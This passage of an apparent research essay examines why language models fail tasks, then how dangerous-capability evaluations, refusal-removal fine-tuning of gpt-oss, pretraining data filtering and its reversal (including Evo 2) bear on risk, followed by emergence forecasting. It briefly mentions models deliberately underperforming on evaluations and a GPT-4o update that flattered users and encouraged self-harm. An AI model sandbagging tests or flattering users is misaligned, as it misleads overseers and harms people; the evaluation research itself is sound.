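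A method that uses individual examples can solve the same task quickly. It treats each example as a set of linear equations about the hidden lists, and it almost always needs no more than about twice as many examples as there are possible words. The training data therefore contains enough information to solve the task, and the network can represent the answer. A learner restricted to averages would face the same obstacle even with more data of the same kind or a larger network.

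Some search tasks exceed what single vectors can represent at any practical size. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed a family of queries and documents and proved that single vectors must grow exponentially to handle it, while multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size. On ANDOR, a test they built from these cases, fine-tuning barely helped leading single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector ones, as one would expect from the proof.

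### How the diagnosis of multiplication changed

In 2023, multiplication seemed to expose a limit of transformers. Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems right when asked directly. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large set of problems. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when that data included written steps. They concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen and don't learn a general procedure.

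They also argued that errors accumulate as problems grow. That argument is about reliability, and a model with a lower error rate can solve larger problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't rule out multiplication in one pass either, because TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can multiply numbers of any length.

Other researchers soon trained transformers to multiply without writing any steps. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen and colleagues changed how the problems represented the positions of digits. A model with 100 million parameters, trained on 300,000 examples, then multiplied numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly, whereas the usual training failed at four digits. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with written steps and gradually removed them. The model then multiplied nine-digit numbers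 with up to 99% accuracy. With ordinary training, the same model didn't get beyond four digits.

Bai and colleagues' two-layer network, which learned to multiply with the same method, helps explain why ordinary training fails. In 23 × 18, the last digit comes from 3 × 8 = 24, which gives 4 and carries 2. The middle digit needs two products and the carry, 2 × 8 + 3 × 1 + 2 = 21, which gives 1 and carries 2. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit still depends on a single product of digits, but the fourth digit from the end depends on four products and on a carry that comes from six more.

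The successful network's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer. The network trained in the ordinary way never formed these links between positions. It settled into a *local optimum*, where every small change to the parameters increases the loss, although a much better solution exists further away. Training the network to predict the running sum, such as the 21 in the example, led it to form the links.

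These results show that the earlier failures on four-digit problems came from the training method, not a limit of the architecture. They don't resolve the other issue Dziri and colleagues found, because the new models mostly solved problems of sizes covered in training. A model that multiplies nine-digit numbers may still fail with numbers longer than any in its training data.

The multiplication case also shows that failure after a long training run does not prove an architectural limit. Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, studied ARC, a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule for changing a colored grid. In another group's experiments, a transformer still scored 0% on one puzzle after training on a million examples of it. Ingram and Merritt call this "definitive evidence that the ceiling is architectural, not data-limited". But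 the multiplication experiments also produced zero accuracy under ordinary training, and another training method removed the failure.

Their own experiments also have a simpler possible explanation. After fine-tuning, a model with 1.7 million parameters got over 80% of individual cells right on 210 of 302 tasks, but under 10% of whole grids. They attribute this to an inability to combine local patterns into a complete solution. But if a model got each cell right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete a 10-by-10 grid correctly only about 0.6% of the time. The gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that the model has particular difficulty combining patterns.

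### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A similar dispute arose over reasoning models in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested these models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten disks. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had run into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

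Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that flaws in the tests explained the collapse. Lawsen pointed out that long solutions don't fit within the output limit, and that models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. Several models succeeded when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen also showed that some items in another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Pairs of people must cross a river under a rule about who may be together, and a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across.

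Output length explains only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, while thirteen disks would take about 82,000. Writing a program is also an easier test, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the training data probably contained many solutions. A model can recall such a program without being able to carry out its steps reliably. Even a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 1,023 in a row only 36% of the time.

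The unsolvable items don't explain every River Crossing failure either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, yet solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If so, the model may have failed because it had too few examples in its training data.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which largely removed the output length problem, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. More pairs do not always make the puzzle harder, because if the boat holds four, two pairs can keep crossing and one pair returning until everyone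 is across.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Each call gave the model the current position and asked for one move, and the system chose each move by a vote among repeated calls. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The result shows that a model able to do every step can still fail to write out a long solution in one attempt because of occasional errors, which a system can catch. It doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy, because the prompt contained it.

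### Tokenization, written reasoning and tools

A limit on one forward pass, or even on one model, may not apply to a deployed system, because the developer can change how text reaches the model, let it reason in writing, or give it tools. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 got around tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, by spelling out a word to count its letters.

Tokenization also affected the results on LIMIT. S and colleagues replaced its attributes with single-token nouns that had dissimilar meanings. Without fine-tuning, a multi-vector model's recall@2 rose from 27% to 97%, while a single-vector model's recall@10 rose only from about 1% to 3%. Much of the multi-vector model's original failure therefore came from the words used for the attributes, while the single-vector model had other problems.

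Counting identical items shows where written reasoning stops helping. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of a repeated symbol and measured how long a string each model could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Models from the latest release years had context windows (the amount of text a model can take in) about 80 times as large as those from the earliest, but their median count was only 1.6 times as high. The count also depended on the separator. One leading model could count to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs.

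Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. They suggest that written notes help when a model can link each note to a particular place in the input. When tracking objects that are being swapped, a model can write down where each object is after one swap and continue from the next. When all the items look alike, it can't easily tell which item it had reached when it wrote a note.

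No theorem predicts this limit. In principle, a transformer that writes out enough steps can count much further. In six open models, the early layers still carried a weak signal of the count after the answers had become wrong, so the models contained some information about the count that they didn't turn into an exact answer.

A short computer program can count any number of items exactly, but a model that uses one may still fail, depending on how the program gets the text. If the program reads the original text directly, the model's own limit on counting no longer matters. If the model has to copy the text into its request to the program, it may make mistakes in the copy. Dai and Fan asked two models to do this copying, and both reproduced the sequence exactly only up to a few hundred items.

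## What a failed dangerous-capability test shows

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat. If the model fails, its developer may release it with fewer safeguards. Whether that is wise depends on why the model failed, because the cause affects how long the failure will last.

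If the ability is latent, a better prompt or a few training examples may be enough for the model to pass the test. Excess description length measures how much information that takes. *Bits That Count* points out that a model that has dangerous knowledge but has not yet been prompted correctly poses a very different risk from a model without the knowledge. If the model lacks training data, the failure lasts until someone with the data and a modest budget trains it further, whereas overcoming a lack of capacity takes a stronger model or a better method.

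A model that fails a dangerous-capability test can get the same score whether it lacks training data or capacity. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares safety evaluations to a laboratory test that finds less of a protein in treated cells. The treatment may have slowed the protein's production or sped up its breakdown, and only further experiments can show which. A model may also hold back on purpose, which can look like either missing data or missing capacity.

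### Who can repair the failure

Users of a closed model can't change its parameters, but they can paste missing facts into the prompt or let the model search the web. The developer can watch for misuse and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

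Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data. Customers can then fill gaps in its training, although the developer can inspect the data, limit its amount and end the service. A safety test of such a model should include at least as much fine-tuning as a customer can buy.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can train it further, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make harmful training expensive.

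| Why the model failed | Closed model | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | Any user may find the right prompt, but the developer can respond | A few training examples may be enough, but the developer can respond | A few training examples may be enough, and the developer can't recall the model |
| Missing training data | Users can supply facts in the prompt, but only the developer can retrain | Customers can add data within the developer's limits | Anyone with the data and some computing power can add it |
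| Missing capacity | Lasts until the developer improves the model or someone finds a better method | The same | Lasts until someone finds a better method or builds a stronger model |

The training budget may matter less than the data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Filling a gap in the training data is therefore easy if the data already exist, but can be very hard if someone has to produce them.

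### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models for download, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as an attacker could. The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

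The study can help diagnose why the model fails because its parts address different causes. The researchers trained one version of the model only to stop refusing, which tests for latent ability. They trained another to stop refusing and to use a web browser, which supplies missing facts. This version also practised on biology problems, including a set the researchers built to improve its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols.

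Refusals hid much of what the model could do. On a test of written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully trained version scored above OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and adding the browser. Even with targeted practice, the model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

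The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model also did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

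Training helped less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No model they tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. The model had already trained extensively on these general skills, so a shortage of cybersecurity examples is not the most likely explanation.

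The model also failed some challenges because it was unreliable. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from repeated attempts that it would need an estimated 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once. An attacker working in private may be able to tolerate that many failures, but one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably can't.

The study did not rule out missing training data as a cause of the remaining failures in biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might have improved the model further, but they did not test this. The browser supplies some of the missing facts, though a model that looks up a fact may use it less well than one that learned it from many documents.

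Wallace and colleagues made one indirect check by comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini. The two models match on general tests, but OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data in the same way. After similar training to stop refusals, the models also performed about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little from quickly adding biology data to gpt-oss.

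This is weak evidence, because halving the data should have only a small effect. BLOOM-176B gained about 10 points on trivia for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, halving the documents would lower the score by about 3 points, and some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points. Removing nearly every document on a subject could have a much larger effect.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models and found that it added little to what was already available. They did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do. They warn that several releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level, so developers also have to consider a model's absolute level of ability.

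### Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining

Filtering experiments produce failures with a known cause. If an otherwise identical model passes after training on the full data, the model trained on filtered data has the capacity and lacks only exposure to the removed material. Researchers can then measure how much training it takes to restore the ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess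 from the options alone.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers scored each answer without showing the model the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the alternative safeguards in the study.

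O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a very large amount, because anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the model's pretraining data. The researchers expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. The collection of documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000, and genuinely hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

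Filtered models still did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A further safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no defense in the study withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt. The experiment also used weak models. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test, so it had learned only a little hazardous biology that filtering could have prevented.

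In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens from the training data. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was about a 30th. Both gaps between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

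They then trained each filtered model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, but found a more than tenfold advantage over other safeguards. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so neither study's figures are reliable estimates for another model.

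Larger models also needed less data to recover, relative to their pretraining compute. Filtering can therefore leave a larger model further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, even though it needs relatively less data to catch up. Testing the filtered model alone would show only how far behind it is.

Casper and colleagues conclude from such studies that the effects of filtering last longer when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it covers a niche topic or a general tendency, such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while a general tendency doesn't depend on such knowledge. Filtering will probably delay an attacker less if the missing material follows a pattern that a few examples can teach, such as a rule of grammar.

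### What further training restored in Evo 2

Biological models are a useful test of that idea because related organisms have similar DNA. Evo 2 is a downloadable model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, other animals and plants, and the model did poorly on human viruses as a result.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 viral genomes and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next letter. Random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 because DNA has four letters.

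The median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the genomes used for training, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on the held-out genomes. A control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on the same held-out genomes, which was not a statistically significant difference from 3.55. This suggests that the model learned a lot about its training genomes but perhaps only a little that applied to other viruses.

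Black and colleagues also tested the model on a prediction task relevant to misuse, using a virus it had never seen. Further training restored some of the model's ability, raising its score from about 0.5 to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing specialized tool did better, scoring 0.8.

The training helped more when the test viruses were closely related to the training viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that after a short training run, the model predicted a close relative's DNA about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data. For more distant relatives, a much longer run reduced perplexity by about 20% in one case and did not significantly improve it in another.

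Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 may already have had some of the ability it seemed to lack in the original test. They compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. Evo 2 scored only 0.034, which earlier work had taken as evidence that it knew little about human viruses. Further training raised the score to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered model. But a simple formula fitted to the network's internal signals reached 0.159 without changing the model.

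That formula used labelled examples, which may explain part of its success. The same method gave a correlation of about 0.10 when applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's internal signals clearly contained more relevant information than Llama's, but its correlation of 0.159 overstates how much of that information came from pretraining. Wei and colleagues describe the restored ability as modest and not readily exploitable.

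The skill needed to restore filtered knowledge is also becoming easier to obtain. Over a weekend in March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated Black's experiment for about $760 using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Median perplexity on held-out viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which again was not statistically significant. Lukosiute had access to training code that other researchers had published since the first experiment, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent contributed. Righetti and colleagues think the immediate risk is low because better public models exist, but they no longer consider filtering a sufficient safeguard on its own.

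### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

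According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires developers that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The effort must match both what potential attackers could do and how people will use the model. Examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computing time per answer.

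These requirements concern how hard evaluators try, and the measures in the summary don't include explaining why the model still failed. But matching a capable attacker implies some diagnosis. If an attacker could obtain data that the developer filtered out, evaluators need to put comparable data back rather than only prompt the filtered model.

A test can also miss an ability if the model gets too few attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported results from five attempts on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance.

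METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on the Code in its outline of a safety framework (2025). The outline calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, tests that other researchers can reproduce, and "appropriate safety margins", which are the gaps developers keep between a model's measured ability and the level they consider dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards.

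How far a model scores below a danger threshold can be a poor guide to the effort needed to reach it. The released gpt-oss scored zero on written questions about biological threats, but it could answer many of them once it stopped refusing. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60% and the model's best score is 45%. That 15-point margin may be enough if the model lacks capacity and the developer will test it again soon. If the model lacks data, and restoring similar data has added 20 points in comparable models, the margin is too small.

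*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations before release need to account for plausible gains from additional biological data. A developer could do this by training a copy of the model on the material it filtered out, under secure conditions, and reporting how much the copy's score rises. The developer is often well placed to run this test because it chose what to remove and may still have the documents.

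GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy linked each level of ability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic released a substantially revised version on February 24, 2026. The version that took effect on July 8, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review. A risk report would be a natural place to say whether a model failed for lack of data or lack of capacity, and an outside reviewer could check the evidence.

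### When elicitation can bound risk

A developer that elicits a model's ability well enough can use the result as an upper limit on what attackers will achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the process into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer task that requires similar skills, gets the best performance it can on that task, and uses the result to estimate the upper limit on harm.

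If a team of 100 full-time specialists can't get a model to do something dangerous, lone terrorists probably can't either. The team probably has more labor and skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and both groups could use newly published methods. OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it tested gpt-oss using its own best training methods.

The comparison becomes harder to defend as methods improve. Redwood Research limits its argument to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and recommends repeating the tests when either changes. A developer can do this with a closed model and respond if the score rises. If the weights are downloadable, the developer's testers would have to match what anyone might later do to improve the model, which no team can do. Lukosiute's weekend experiment suggests that coding agents are also narrowing the skill gap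 between specialist testers and other users.

Even a skilled team can underestimate a model. The team may have too few examples for fine-tuning to work, or its examples may teach the model a poor strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to imitate people could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that people wouldn't use, but only if the model tries them and the testers can recognize a good result. Redwood Research accepts some underestimation as long as the safety margin is large enough to cover it.

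The last of the four steps can also fail. A model that finds errors in written protocols won't necessarily be able to help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, as Batalis points out, and a model that misses those errors may still help in other ways. Knowing why the model failed the safer task makes the estimate more credible. If it had too few training examples of that task, the failure implies little about the dangerous one, but a weakness at long, multi-step work is likely to affect both.

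Elicitation can give a useful upper limit on a closed model's dangerous capabilities for a short period, provided that the testers are clearly more capable than the likely attackers and have at least the same data. For a model with downloadable weights, a similar result is better treated as an estimate of the resources needed to make the model dangerous with current methods.

### Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm

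A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the dangerous task at all. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers that treat a model's resistance to many kinds of further training and other tampering as strong evidence of inability.

O'Brien and colleagues' own experiment shows why an argument that a model is unable to do something has to specify the conditions. Their filtered models could not answer many questions from memory, and extensive training restored little of the knowledge, but the models could answer when the prompt included the right passage. An inability argument based on that training test would be sound for a model without access to the relevant documents, but not for the same model with a search tool if the facts are easy to find. The researchers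 add that a user with such a tool could often find the facts without the model, so the added danger may be small.

Resistance to training is also different from missing capacity. An unfiltered model of the same size and design learned the material, so the filtered one could have learned it too. The experiment therefore supports the claim that restoring the knowledge takes more than a certain amount of data and training. To make a safety case, the developer would also have to argue that likely attackers can't obtain that much.

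If the developer claims missing capacity instead, it should show that the model still fails after training on relevant data, even with tools and many attempts. If a larger model passes after the same training, that would strengthen the claim that size is the obstacle. Even then, a different training method might teach the smaller model the task, as one did with multiplication.

Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a closed model can remain a useful safeguard even if the developer knows how to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous material and let only trusted users connect it to a database of that material. A developer that releases the weights can't enforce this restriction, because anyone who has the documents can give them to the model. The developer can keep testing its own copy, but it can't withdraw the others if a new method makes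 them dangerous.

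## Forecasting when a failed task will be passed

The cause of a failure affects how soon models are likely to pass the task. A shortage of data can end within weeks if someone collects the missing material or builds a *training environment*, a set of automatically checked tasks used for reinforcement learning. A model that is too small needs more computing power, or training methods that make better use of it. An architectural limit lasts until developers change the design or find a way around it, such as having the model reason in writing or use tools. Trends in computing power don't help much in predicting when that will happen.

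A forecaster who isn't sure of the cause can weigh the possibilities. If $c$ stands for a possible cause, the chance of a pass by time $t$ is

$$P(\text{pass by } t) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{pass by } t \mid c)$$

Suppose a failure has a 50% chance of coming from missing data, a 40% chance of coming from the model's size and a 10% chance of coming from its architecture. If the chance of a pass within a year is 80% when the cause is data, 30% when it is size and 5% when it is architecture, the overall chance is about 53%. If a small fine-tuning run then shows that a few hundred examples are enough for the model to pass, missing data becomes by far the most likely cause, and the forecast should rise to nearly 80%.

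That 80% applies only if someone wants to close the gap. Llama-3 70B still scored at chance on one type of sentence with reflexive pronouns, although a few dozen examples largely fixed the same failure in a much smaller model. An easy fix can go unused for years if the task has no commercial value.

### The emergence law

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, create a trend by fine-tuning these models on the task. They plot accuracy against pretraining loss, $L$, where a lower loss means a stronger model. Accuracy stays flat until the loss falls to some value $E$, and then rises in a roughly straight line:

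$$\text{Accuracy} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

$B$ is the score before the rise, $A$ is the slope after it, and $E$ is the elbow of this hinge-shaped curve. Fine-tuning moves the elbow toward weaker models, and more examples move it further. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, the elbow is at

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues call this formula an emergence law. They fit $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results of many fine-tuning runs, then set $D$ to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should start to pass the task without fine-tuning.

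With invented values of 0.05 for $k$, 1 for $\alpha$ and 1.75 for $C$, the elbow is at a loss of 2.18 after training on 5,000 examples, 2.06 after training on 500, and 1.83 with five examples in a prompt. A model with a loss of 2.0 would therefore beat chance after training on 500 examples, but prompting alone would not work until a stronger model reached a loss of 1.83.

Treating five examples in a prompt like five fine-tuning examples is a simplification, since a model learns differently from the two. But the forecasts changed little as long as $D$ stayed below about ten times the number of examples in the prompt.

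Snell and colleagues tested the method on versions of the open model OpenLLaMA saved during training. They fitted the law to versions with 3 billion parameters and checked its forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast elbow was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts worked with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first passing model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgment), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is slightly uncertain because a forecast made with an intermediate amount of compute narrowly failed.

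They also tried the law on a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark, where Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. It put the elbow at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model is large enough to check this, since the largest has 70 billion. The forecast also assumes the same training data, which reportedly was not optimized for code. Adding code could end the failure without a larger model, so even a good forecast does not show that size is the obstacle.

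The APPS case also shows that an error of 0.1 can matter. The forecast elbow was at more than four times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the two differed by about 0.15 on the loss scale.

The method works only for tasks with training data, and the most useful fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples. Many of the abilities people most want to forecast, such as running a long research project, have no such dataset. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many skills. They also do not determine whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

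Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar shift in the elbow when they gave models from several other families equal practice. This supports the idea that fine-tuning moves the elbow but does not test the extrapolation back to prompting.

Reinforcement learning poses a further problem for any forecast based on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. An emergence law fitted to pretraining loss would make nearly the same forecast for both. According to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage,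 2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

Some sudden jumps come from how researchers score a test. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergence usually appears with all-or-nothing scores, and that a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, would show steady improvement.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is then right about 0.1% of the time at 50% accuracy per token, 3% at 70%, and 35% at 90%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improved steadily. A forecaster who measured accuracy per token would have anticipated the pass.

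Snell and colleagues accept that some metrics hide gradual progress, but they still saw emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer. On those tests, at least, all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump. They also point out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a program with one wrong line may be useless.

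The objection is therefore most useful as forecasting advice. If a continuous measure is rising while the score stays at zero, the model probably needs to perform each step more reliably, and the forecaster can extrapolate the trend. If both are flat, the forecaster has learned very little, because a later jump remains possible.

### Forecasts from public models and from compute

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They took the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain them. Three components explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

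Let $S_m$ be the list of ability scores for model $m$, $C_m$ its training compute, and $E_m$ its error rate on the task to forecast. An *observational scaling law* has two parts:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

The first part describes how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability, so $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families. The second part links ability to error on the task and is the same for every family. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line.

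Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of models, rather than the three to five in a typical family, and found that several supposedly sudden jumps in performance followed a smooth S-curve. They could predict these jumps from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

This approach needs no training and can include closed models whose compute is secret. But it needs at least a few models whose scores have started to rise, because an S-curve fitted to flat scores could rise at any point. It also can't identify the cause of a failure. A model family may turn compute into programming ability efficiently because of its data, design or training method, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ combine the effects of all three.

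Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, go straight from compute, $C$, to accuracy, $Q$. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale $Q$ so that guessing scores zero. They then fit

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

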